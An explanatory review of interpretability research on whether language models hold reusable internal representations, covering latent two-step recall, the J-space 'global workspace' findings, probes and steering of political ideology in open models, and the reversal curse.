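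This is good evidence that Haiku can get from Dallas to Austin through Texas, but it doesn't show that Haiku always does so. Lindsey and colleagues report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route. Because they forced the features to unusual values, the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes to the normal answer. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They published selected successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They call the cases existence proofs, which fairly describes the Dallas result.

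### How often two-step recall happens

Measuring how common this is requires thousands of questions and a test that a computer can score. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was Lula. The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and examined the two steps separately.

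For the step from the song to the singer, they took the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities, as if it were the final layer:

recall = log(probability of "Stevie")

The researchers then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether recall of Stevie was higher with the original wording. At the best layer of the smallest model, recall was higher with the original song than with another song in 71% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The largest model reached 78%.

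For the step from the singer to his mother, they compared the model's predictions after the long prompt with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If *p* and *q* are the two sets of word probabilities, then

H(q, p) = − sum of p(word) × log q(word)

is large when *q* gives little probability to words that *p* favours. The consistency score is the average of H(q, p) and H(p, q), with a minus sign so that a higher score means closer agreement. The researchers nudged the state in the direction that most increases recall of Stevie and checked whether consistency rose. It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again against 50% by chance.

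Both steps succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. That figure is an average, and results differed widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed a threshold of 64%, the rate expected if each step succeeds 80% of the time. One type that passed in all three models included the prompt "The national anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera is named". Chakwera was then president of Malawi.

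These percentages measure how often a score moved in the right direction, however slightly, so 46% doesn't mean the model answered 46% of the questions correctly. They may understate what the model can do, because the researchers looked at one route through one layer at a time and the model may have others. But the study didn't rule out shortcuts, such as an association learned from a web page that mentions both Chakwera and Malawi's anthem.

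### Removing the shortcuts

Later that year, several of the same researchers dealt with this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). They give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. A model could also say "United States" because the actress's name often appears near it, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

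Their test, SOCRATES, removes such questions in several steps. The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document. They also asked each model the question with the name taken out, so that it mentioned only "the person". If the model still got it right, they didn't count that question for that model. Nor did they count answers in which the model wrote down the middle step. This left 7,232 questions before the checks on individual models. The score covers only questions where the model knows both facts separately:

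score = two-step questions answered correctly ÷ two-step questions where the model knows both facts

They tested 41 models, and the two best did very well on some questions and very badly on others.

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle step is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Middle step is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The low overall score mostly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers counted 6,975 questions where the intermediate answer is a year and only 166 where it is a country. The high scores for countries therefore come from few questions, although they held up when the researchers used Google to extend their search for shortcuts to the whole web.

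GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps. It had the facts and could combine them in writing, but usually not in its activations alone. For example, Angela Merkel was born in 1954, the year Ernest Hemingway won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A model might have learned both facts and still fail to say immediately who won the prize in the year Merkel was born. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together, or already combined.

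They also looked inside a small model, Mistral 7B, for signs of the middle step. They copied the model's internal state at the end of a description such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then produced "1984". The model produced the middle step more often when it was a country than when it was a year, in line with the scores. So models seem to fail partly because they never form the internal state for the middle step.

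The strictest check used OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all of its training text in order, so the researchers could be sure that the model had never seen the starting name and the answer together in one training sequence. The model learned both single facts in 110 cases, and in 13 of those it answered the two-step question correctly at some point in training. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before it could combine them. The success rate is low, but stored text doesn't explain the successes well.

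When the team built a similar set of questions without its precautions against shortcuts, average scores were about three times as high. The team also checked an older test about celebrities. In 85% of its questions, and in all of those about the capital of a celebrity's country, the name and the answer appeared together somewhere in one public collection of training text. Questions about famous leaders probably have the same problem. A model asked for the capital of the country Merkel governed could answer "Berlin" without identifying Germany, because many articles mention her and Berlin together. Even "the capital of the state where Obama was born" is a poor test, because the answer is also his birthplace.

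The models tested on SOCRATES date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do more without writing out the middle step. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, scored close to 100% on 50 two-step questions in Anthropic's 2026 research on how models hold such steps internally. Those questions differ from the ones in SOCRATES, so the score doesn't show whether newer models still have difficulty with years.

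### Finding the words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to look for middle steps. The method assumes that if a model represents "Texas" in a usable form, its internal state should make the word more likely to appear in later output, even if it doesn't appear in this answer.

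The researchers measured how a small change in the state at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final state ÷ change in state at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers, because each number in the earlier state can affect every number in the final one. Multiplying a state *h* by J estimates where that state would push the final layer in a typical text. The model's own last step then converts the result into word probabilities:

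word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *W* is the table that turns the model's final state into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a state might make "Texas" more likely in one prompt by accident, and the lens is meant to find states that make the word more likely across many contexts. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations, and about 25 of these directions are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations made up of these few directions the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

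Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's state, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

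If the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8", swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, at different depths in the network. Swapping the middle step had its effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number of legs.

Another experiment tested whether the model's answers depend on the J-space. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the middle step without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although it made up just 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped that part from altering the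 J-space further along. A probe might have found the middle step in either part, so probes alone are not enough to show which information the model uses to answer.

### One France for several questions

A model with a single representation of France should be able to use it to answer different questions. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes four prompts that ask for France's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers made exactly the same swap in each one, replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China". The answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

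This is close to the representation view's claim about Merkel, that the model uses one state to answer questions about her office, her party and her country. But the results were mixed when Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. The intended answer came first in 76 swaps, or 40%. When they doubled the size of the swap, which would turn strengths of 5 and 0 into −5 and 10, it came first in 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. In most failures, the original word was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, so the model may have been using some other representation.

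The four categories did not include people. The basic lens also covers only single-token words, and "Angela Merkel" takes several tokens, though the researchers describe extensions for longer names. Countries did well here and in SOCRATES, which is encouraging for questions that go from a leader to a country and then to something else. But a model may not represent a little-known minister as clearly as it represents France.

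### What the models lost and kept

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten most active word directions at each position in the text, over a range of layers. They spared any word the model was about to say, so that a wrong answer wouldn't simply mean they had blocked the right word. They did this at three strengths, each affecting more layers than the last.

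Under the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5's score on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. It also did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5. But it judged whether a review was positive, found answers in a given passage and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, about as well as before. Its maths scores fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

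Without the J-space, the model still continued ordinary text fluently, but it sometimes missed what the context implied. In one passage, the right continuation depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The intact model inferred the nationality from the context, while the model without the J-space gave a plausible but generic continuation.

According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. If so, a model can probably answer "Where was Barack Obama born?" without it, but would need it to answer "What is the capital of the state where Reagan was born?" unless it had a shortcut. A correct answer to the first question would then be weak evidence that the model can use what it knows about a leader in a new way. Questions that combine facts would be a better test, especially if nobody is likely to have written down the combination.

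The evidence on simple recall is mixed, however. MMLU gives the model possible answers to choose from. On TriviaQA, the model has to produce the answer itself, and its score dropped well below Haiku 4.5's. Gurnee and colleagues group TriviaQA with tasks that depend on content the model has inferred. That may be right, since a quiz question often describes a person without naming them, but then "simple facts" covers fewer questions than one might expect. A question that names Obama and asks for his birthplace probably counts as a simple fact, while one that describes him and asks who he is may not.

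This also seems to conflict with the France experiment, where changing the J-space changed the answer to "The capital of France is", even though completing that sentence requires only one fact. The most likely explanation is that the model has more than one way to get from France to Paris. Removing "France" from the J-space leaves information about the country elsewhere, while inserting "China" pushes the later layers toward Beijing. A successful swap therefore shows that the model can use a representation to answer, but it takes a successful deletion test to show that the model needs that representation.

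A similar split appeared with a passage in Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required naming or reasoning about the language but had little effect on how the model continued the text, so the model evidently also had the information in a form that the swap didn't affect.

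A model that correctly answers an easy question about a leader without its J-space may still be using more than surface wording. More than nine tenths of the variation in its activations lies outside the J-space, and the work on single facts found that models retrieve information about a person at the name itself, before they process the question. The deletion experiment shows only that models can answer easy questions without the J-space, the small set of representations they can readily put into words and reuse.

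### Outside assessments and replications

The name "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and share selected information through a common channel. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they agree that the J-space has much the same function as this channel. It makes a few pieces of information available to many processes, and the model depends on it for flexible tasks but not for routine ones. They think such evidence can settle whether models are merely "parrots", because researchers can now examine the structures that produce a model's words.

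Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences between the model and the brain. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, either fully or not at all, and in their first draft they objected that the study hadn't shown this in the model. Anthropic's team then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the state usually settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache call this and a related result signs of limited capacity, though they say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those in people. The J-space has about 25 active words, while human working memory usually holds three or four items, but many of the words overlap in meaning, and a later analysis put the number of separate ideas at around six.

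Another of their suggestions led to an experiment with a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. So the model could reach the obvious answer without this representation but needed it to do something less obvious with the same information, as one would expect if easy recall and flexible use depend on partly different mechanisms.

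Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team did the earlier work on athletes, reports in the same collection of commentaries that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. The main result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. *JLence*, a personal software project, reimplements the lens and its experiments on four small Qwen and Gemma models. Its checks on the calculation show that the code computes the lens correctly, but they don't test whether the larger claims hold for those models.

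Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming but doesn't accept every detail, and he expects that some findings may not carry over to other models. Researchers at Eleos AI Research, who also contributed a commentary, consider the case for a full workspace inconclusive. Nanda's explanation is that a shared representation is efficient when many parts of a model produce or use the same concept, much as programmers write a piece of code once and reuse it. If only one part of the model needs a piece of information, the model may never put it in the shared format. By that reasoning, a model is likely to have a widely usable representation of Germany, but it may store an obscure fact about a German minister in a form it can use for only one kind of question.

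## Placing a politician on the left–right scale

Elizabeth Warren and Joe Manchin both sat in the US Senate as Democrats, but most people who follow American politics would put Warren well to the left of Manchin. A politician's position on the left–right scale sums up hundreds of votes and speeches and is a matter of degree, so a model can't look it up as a single fact, as it could a birthplace. A model that only matched patterns could give a passable answer by relying on the politician's party, or by repeating phrases such as "progressive champion" that journalists attach to certain names. On the representation view, the model has an internal quantity that is higher for more conservative politicians, and it uses this quantity when it writes about them.

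### Reading a voting score from a name

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for such a quantity. Training the probes required a number for each politician, so they used DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from recorded votes in Congress. It places lawmakers in a space with few dimensions, where those who usually vote together are close and those who rarely do are far apart. The first dimension roughly matches the liberal–conservative divide and runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

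The researchers took all 552 people with a score for the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021: 449 from the House of Representatives, 102 senators and the president. They asked a model to generate a statement by each person, described as "a politician in the United States", and started its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The prompt did not mention the person's party or state. They recorded the model's activations at the end of this prompt, before it had written anything.

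They did this with Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three open models with 7 billion weights each. All three are small and now old. Llama 2's main training text ends in September 2022. Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama 2, so using all three is closer to running two independent tests than three.

Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads, and the researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the 1,024 heads. If *a* is the list of 128 numbers that a head produces for a lawmaker and *y* is the lawmaker's score, the probe looks for the weights *w* that minimise

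sum over lawmakers of (y − w·a)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The first part penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights. λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the second penalty. This method is called ridge regression. The probe had 128 weights and only 276 lawmakers to fit them on, so without the penalty it could have fitted accidental details of those lawmakers. The researchers then tested the probe on the other 276 lawmakers and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

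They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the lawmakers in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. As a check, they shuffled the scores so that each lawmaker had someone else's.

| Model | Best single head | Average of the 32 best heads | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.152 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.140 |
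| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.156 |

Many heads in the middle layers scored around 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on a few heads that scored well by chance. Probes that could also fit curves did hardly any better, scoring 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models represent ideology along a straight line in their activations.

### Would the party label be enough?

These correlations are high, but almost everyone in Congress belongs to one of two parties, and the parties' scores barely overlap. A head that recorded only a person's party would put nearly every Republican to the right of nearly every Democrat. The paper gives no baseline for such a head, so the two below come from simple arithmetic for an idealised Congress, not from the study.

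Suppose that the two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap. Spread the lawmakers' ranks evenly from 0 to 1. The Democrats then average 1/4 and the Republicans 3/4, so each party's average is 1/4 away from the middle:

variance of all the ranks = 1/12

variance of the party averages = (1/4)² = 1/16

share of the variance due to party = 1/16 ÷ 1/12 = 3/4

If a probe gets every party right but orders the members of each party at random, its rank correlation equals this share, 0.75. If it gives everyone in a party the same number, its correlation is the square root of the share, about 0.87. A split of 53 to 47 between the parties would change either figure by less than 0.01.

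By the second baseline, a list of party labels would do slightly better than the best single head in any of the three models. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore not enough by itself to show that a model distinguishes Warren from Manchin. But a probe gives each lawmaker a different number, so its predictions have no ties. If those numbers reflected only party and irrelevant variation, the correlation should be 0.75 at most, and all three models did better than that.

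The same assumptions also give a rough idea of how much better:

overall rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × rank correlation within the parties

This implies a correlation within the parties of about 0.4 for the best single heads and about 0.5 for the averages of 32 heads. So the heads probably contain some information about who is more conservative within a party, but far from enough to rank all its members.

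Even this could come from something cruder than knowledge of a person's politics. A model may be less certain of a moderate's party, which would pull that person toward the middle of the scale. It could also use the person's home state, since a Democrat from West Virginia is likely to be more conservative than one from Massachusetts. A direct test would calculate the correlation separately for each party, but the figures Kim and colleagues published combine the two.

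One of their other checks doesn't rule out the party explanation. They replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which scrambles much of the scale, and the best heads' correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. This shows that the probes can't fit any set of labels equally well. But the scrambled scores still differ a good deal between the parties. For example, a Republican score of 0.5 becomes −0.96, while a Democratic score of −0.4 becomes 0.76, so a probe that detected only party could still do moderately well.

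### Asking a model to compare two senators

Separate correlations for each party do exist for a model's answers, as opposed to its activations. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, had ChatGPT-3.5 compare the senators of the same Congress two at a time. For each of the 5,151 possible pairs, they asked which senator was more conservative or more liberal. They then turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each senator a score *s* such that

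P(A comes out as more conservative than B) = exp(s of A) ÷ (exp(s of A) + exp(s of B))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that best account for all the answers together. These scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

A senator's party can't determine their rank within that party, so ChatGPT must have used other information. Some of the ordering may have come from the senator's state, which the prompts included along with the party. The study also can't show that the much smaller models in the probing experiments contain the same information. Still, these are the clearest results on whether a model can rank politicians of the same party.

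ChatGPT's rankings also differ from DW-NOMINATE's, so it was not simply reciting the published scores. It ranked Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator, while DW-NOMINATE puts him closer to the centre because he sometimes votes against the Democrats. It ranked Mitch McConnell as the second most conservative, while DW-NOMINATE ranks him 38th. It also placed Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, although DW-NOMINATE has no overlap between the parties in the Senate.

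ChatGPT's scores also reflected the senators' reputations. They correlated at 0.941 with a scale that two political scientists had built from the judgements of 1,110 political activists. Wu and colleagues found that adding the senators' voting scores to ChatGPT's scores did not significantly improve predictions of the activists' scale. ChatGPT may have merely absorbed what commentators write about McConnell, but most voters also know senators by reputation and have never looked at their voting records.

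The team repeated the exercise for gun control. Sanders, the most liberal senator overall, ranked in the middle of the Democrats. A model that applied one general left–right score to every issue would have put him at the liberal end on guns too. The gun-control scores also helped predict how senators voted on a gun law passed in 2022, after the model's training data ended.

### Could the models have memorised the scores?

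DW-NOMINATE scores are available online, so the probes might only be detecting numbers the models had memorized. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining them, to 400 American news outlets. The prompt now asked for a statement from a news source, and the reply began with, for example, "Fox News reported that". They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate articles.

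The average of the 32 best heads had a rank correlation with these ratings of 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. Memorised voting scores can't explain this, because news outlets don't have them. The probes must have detected something that lawmakers and news outlets have in common.

The result also counts against the idea that the heads record only party membership, since outlets don't belong to a party. But many articles mention Fox News alongside Republicans, so a head that tracked how strongly a name is associated with either party would do well on both lists. That association would also vary in degree, like a position on a scale. A supporter of the pattern-matching view could call it word association, while a supporter of the representation view could reply that it is an internal state that stands for political leaning, whatever the model learned it from.

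In another test, Kim and colleagues had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, rather than on named lawmakers, and applied a probe to each token. In one essay, the probe predicted a liberal slant where the model listed the benefits of immigration and a conservative slant where it described the problems. These examples are easy to interpret, but the researchers left a systematic test for later work.

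*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) and a thesis with the same main title (Zhang, 2026) extend this research to other tasks. In the thesis, Zhang trained probes on lawmakers' names in Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images, and applied them to the official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The portraits' average scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. Zhang notes that the model may have recognised some of the faces. Even so, a name and a photograph would lead to related internal states, as the representation view predicts. But a correlation of 0.54 is low enough that party alone could produce it.

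Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, replaced the political prompt with one that only asked the models to spell the same lawmakers' names backwards. The best attention heads still predicted the voting scores, with rank correlations of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5. The correlations with the original prompt were 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833.

So a model retrieves something about a politician's leaning as soon as it reads the name, much as earlier work found that models retrieve an athlete's sport. By the arithmetic above, though, party could account for nearly all of the spelling-task result. Information about the left–right order of politicians within a party seems to appear mainly when the model has to write something political.

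### Pushing the text to the left or right

To find out whether the models use this information, Kim and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations while a model was writing:

new a = a + α × σ × w

σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary, and α sets the strength of the push, with negative values for liberal and positive for conservative. The researchers applied this push to between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads at every token. The three models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, such as gun control and climate change, at strengths from −30 to 30. Beyond that range, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent.

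GPT-4o then rated the slant of each statement on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings had agreed closely with the average of ten people's ratings. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and the slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Llama 2 wrote about "systemic injustices" in the immigration system when pushed to the left, and wrote in favor of controlled immigration and against "socialism or globalism" when pushed to the right.

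The effect depended on the layer. Changing heads in the first 21 layers of Llama 2 gave a correlation of 0.540, but changing heads in the last 11 gave −0.022. One head in layer 26 was still among the model's ten best at predicting lawmakers' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.840. A probe can therefore find a politician's position in layers where changing the heads has almost no effect on the slant of the text.

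The researchers also tested two events that took place after Llama 2's training text ended, the car workers' strike of 2023 and a 2024 law to promote nuclear power, and listed the facts in the prompt. With only 21 essays on each event, the correlations between α and slant were 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law. The model supported the nuclear law when pushed in either direction, but it cited the climate and disadvantaged communities when pushed to the left, and the need to avoid depending on Russia and China for energy when pushed to the right. Llama 2 can't have memorised opinions about these events, but it could have reused stock arguments about unions and energy.

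None of these experiments involved a politician. They show that the direction affects the slant of a text, but not that a model uses it to answer questions about Warren. To test that, a researcher could move the model's internal representation of Warren to Ted Cruz's place on the scale and ask the model how she would have voted on a bill.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When the probe scored one tweet from each party, the Republican tweet got the higher score about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two measures aren't equivalent, but Tam argues that the gap shows the model has more information about party than its answers reflect.

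Tam then changed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 prompts, including "Bernie Sanders represents". With the direction removed, the model's completion mentioned Vermont and the Senate. When Tam pushed the activations to the left, the model described Sanders as a champion of the working class, and when Tam pushed them to the right, it wrote "the radical left". The push changed the evaluation of Sanders in the text, but the text was still about him.

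The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people. When pushed to the right on public health insurance, it made up a warning from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks about a massive tax increase. Tam takes this as a sign that the direction is linked to information about who argues for what. But names and positions that often occur together in the training text could have the same effect. Some results also didn't fit the pattern. The model invented a warning from Barack Obama against enlarging the Supreme Court when pushed to the left, and defended enlarging it when pushed to the right. Tam illustrates the patterns with examples but doesn't give a success rate.

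### One direction, several kinds of answer

Zhang found that pushing a model to the left or right affects some of its political answers much more than others, whereas the push should affect all of them if the model answered every question from a single political position. In one task, models had to decide whether 240 statements, written by another model in the style of 40 lawmakers, leaned liberal or conservative. When Zhang pushed Llama 2 to the left, it labelled more of the statements as conservative, as if the political centre had moved. When Zhang changed 32 heads, the correlation between the push and the average label was −0.97.

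That figure describes how steady the trend was across seven averages, not how large it was. The trend also didn't hold for every model. When Zhang changed 32 attention heads in Llama 3.1, the correlation was −0.55. Changing 64 reversed the trend, giving a correlation of 0.94.

In the other task, the models had to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while answering as a liberal or a conservative. As liberals, they chose Biden regardless of the push. As conservatives, they gave erratic answers, and pushing Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that the instruction to answer as a liberal may fix the model's state before the push can affect it. The choice of a candidate may also depend on information that the left–right direction doesn't include.

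The training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant can also make its text about politicians more neutral. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 before and after this training on 84 prompts. Given "Donald Trump's presidency was", the raw model continued with "a disaster for the environment", while the trained one offered a neutral list of key aspects. The trained model's states also varied less than a third as much along the partisan direction from prompt to prompt as the raw model's. When Tam pushed both models along single features, such as one that responds to attacks on Biden, the raw model's text became partisan, but the trained model's text stayed balanced.

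Tam concludes that the training leaves the partisan information in place but cuts its connection to the output. If so, a model that gives a bland answer about a senator may still represent where the senator falls on the left–right scale. But the connection may still exist and just be weak. At the same strength, these single features moved the model's internal state along the partisan direction at most about an eighth as far as the full direction did, and in Tam's other study, pushing along the full direction did change the trained model's text.

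### Politicians outside the United States

A left–right scale that a model learned mostly from American news may not suit other countries. Kim and colleagues applied their American probes to 411 political parties around the world and compared the results with the Manifesto Project's left–right ratings. The rank correlation was 0.531 overall. It was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries.

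Nourji trained new probes for 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores that researchers had calculated from votes in much the same way as DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached rank correlations of 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen 2.5. For the American Congresses of the same years, the correlations were between 0.798 and 0.874, so the age of the data can't explain the difference.

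The models were probably trained on less English text about these politicians, and Europe's left–right divide may not match the American one. Part of the gap could also come from Congress having two main parties. A member's party alone is enough to reach 0.75 there, but the European Parliament has several political groups with members from what were then 15 countries, so a party label may be less useful.

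The heads that best predicted American scores also tended to be the best for Europeans. Across the three models, the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either ranking and the one from the backwards-spelling task. Nourji sees this as evidence of a partly shared structure for ideology. That may be right, but both political prompts ended in "said that" and the spelling prompt didn't, which could explain some of the overlap. A fairer comparison would keep the political prompt and train the probes on something unrelated to politics, such as each person's year of birth.

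### Directions that change during a conversation

All of these probes used short prompts, and a direction may not keep its meaning in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, mostly about basic science. They then measured how well it worked later in a conversation:

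margin = sum over questions of (probe's score for the true answer − its score for the false answer)

A negative margin means that the direction has flipped, so false answers now score as true. This happened after the researchers gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. The margin for chakra questions became negative, while the one for general science stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, but on general questions it fell only from 99% to 95%.

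In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with each speaker. It changed much less after a science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adjusting to the role it was playing rather than changing anything like a belief. Interventions also became unreliable. One that normally made the model answer "yes" more often had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation, although it still worked after a conversation about consciousness.

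The study covered few conversations and tested no political direction. If political directions behave the same way, a probe trained on one-line prompts could misplace Warren after a long chat in which the model had played a conservative commentator. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma also showed the flips, but the 4-billion-weight version changed little, so tests on small models could miss the problem. A researcher could check by rerunning the 552 prompts at the end of such a chat, preferably on a larger model than Llama 2.

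## Reversing or changing a fact about a leader

Anyone who knows that Angela Merkel was Germany's first woman chancellor can also say who Germany's first woman chancellor was. When Olaf Scholz replaced her, people who heard the news could work out that the chancellor now belonged to a different party. The facts in a model's weights may not be connected like this. To test this, researchers have asked models for facts in the opposite order from the training text. They have also changed single facts in a model and checked whether its related answers changed too.

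### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about people who don't exist, so that it couldn't have read about them before. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people, every training sentence put the name first, and for another 30, every sentence put the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The team then asked about the people in new wordings and in both orders. The largest version of GPT-3 scored as follows:

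| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Strict marking doesn't explain the zeros, because after training with the name first, the model gave the right name no more probability than another name from the set when given the description. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for random ones. None of the 12 runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference. Adding more training sentences didn't help, and neither did adding a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible.

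The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it was right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for her son.

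This second comparison is weaker. The researchers kept only the pairs that GPT-4 had got right in one direction, so some gap would have appeared even if both directions were equally hard. They also didn't know which order GPT-4's training text had used. GPT-4 may have avoided questions about private individuals, but the first Llama models, which weren't trained to avoid them, showed the same pattern. The gap would probably be smaller for presidents and their mothers, because biographies mention them together in both orders.

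### Why one order isn't enough

When a model trains on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower this quantity:

loss = −log P(name) − log P(description | name)

The second term shrinks as the description becomes more likely after the name. But to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", the model needs a high P(name | description), which isn't in the sum. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may change the model's state for Tereshkova to include her flight without changing its state for the description to include her name. They call this only a sketch of an explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that models look up facts from a person's name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also traces the problem partly to the training objective.

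Berglund and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, which estimated how much each training text had influenced a model's answers. The study used pairs such as "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". Texts with the two parts in the same order had far more influence than texts that reversed them.

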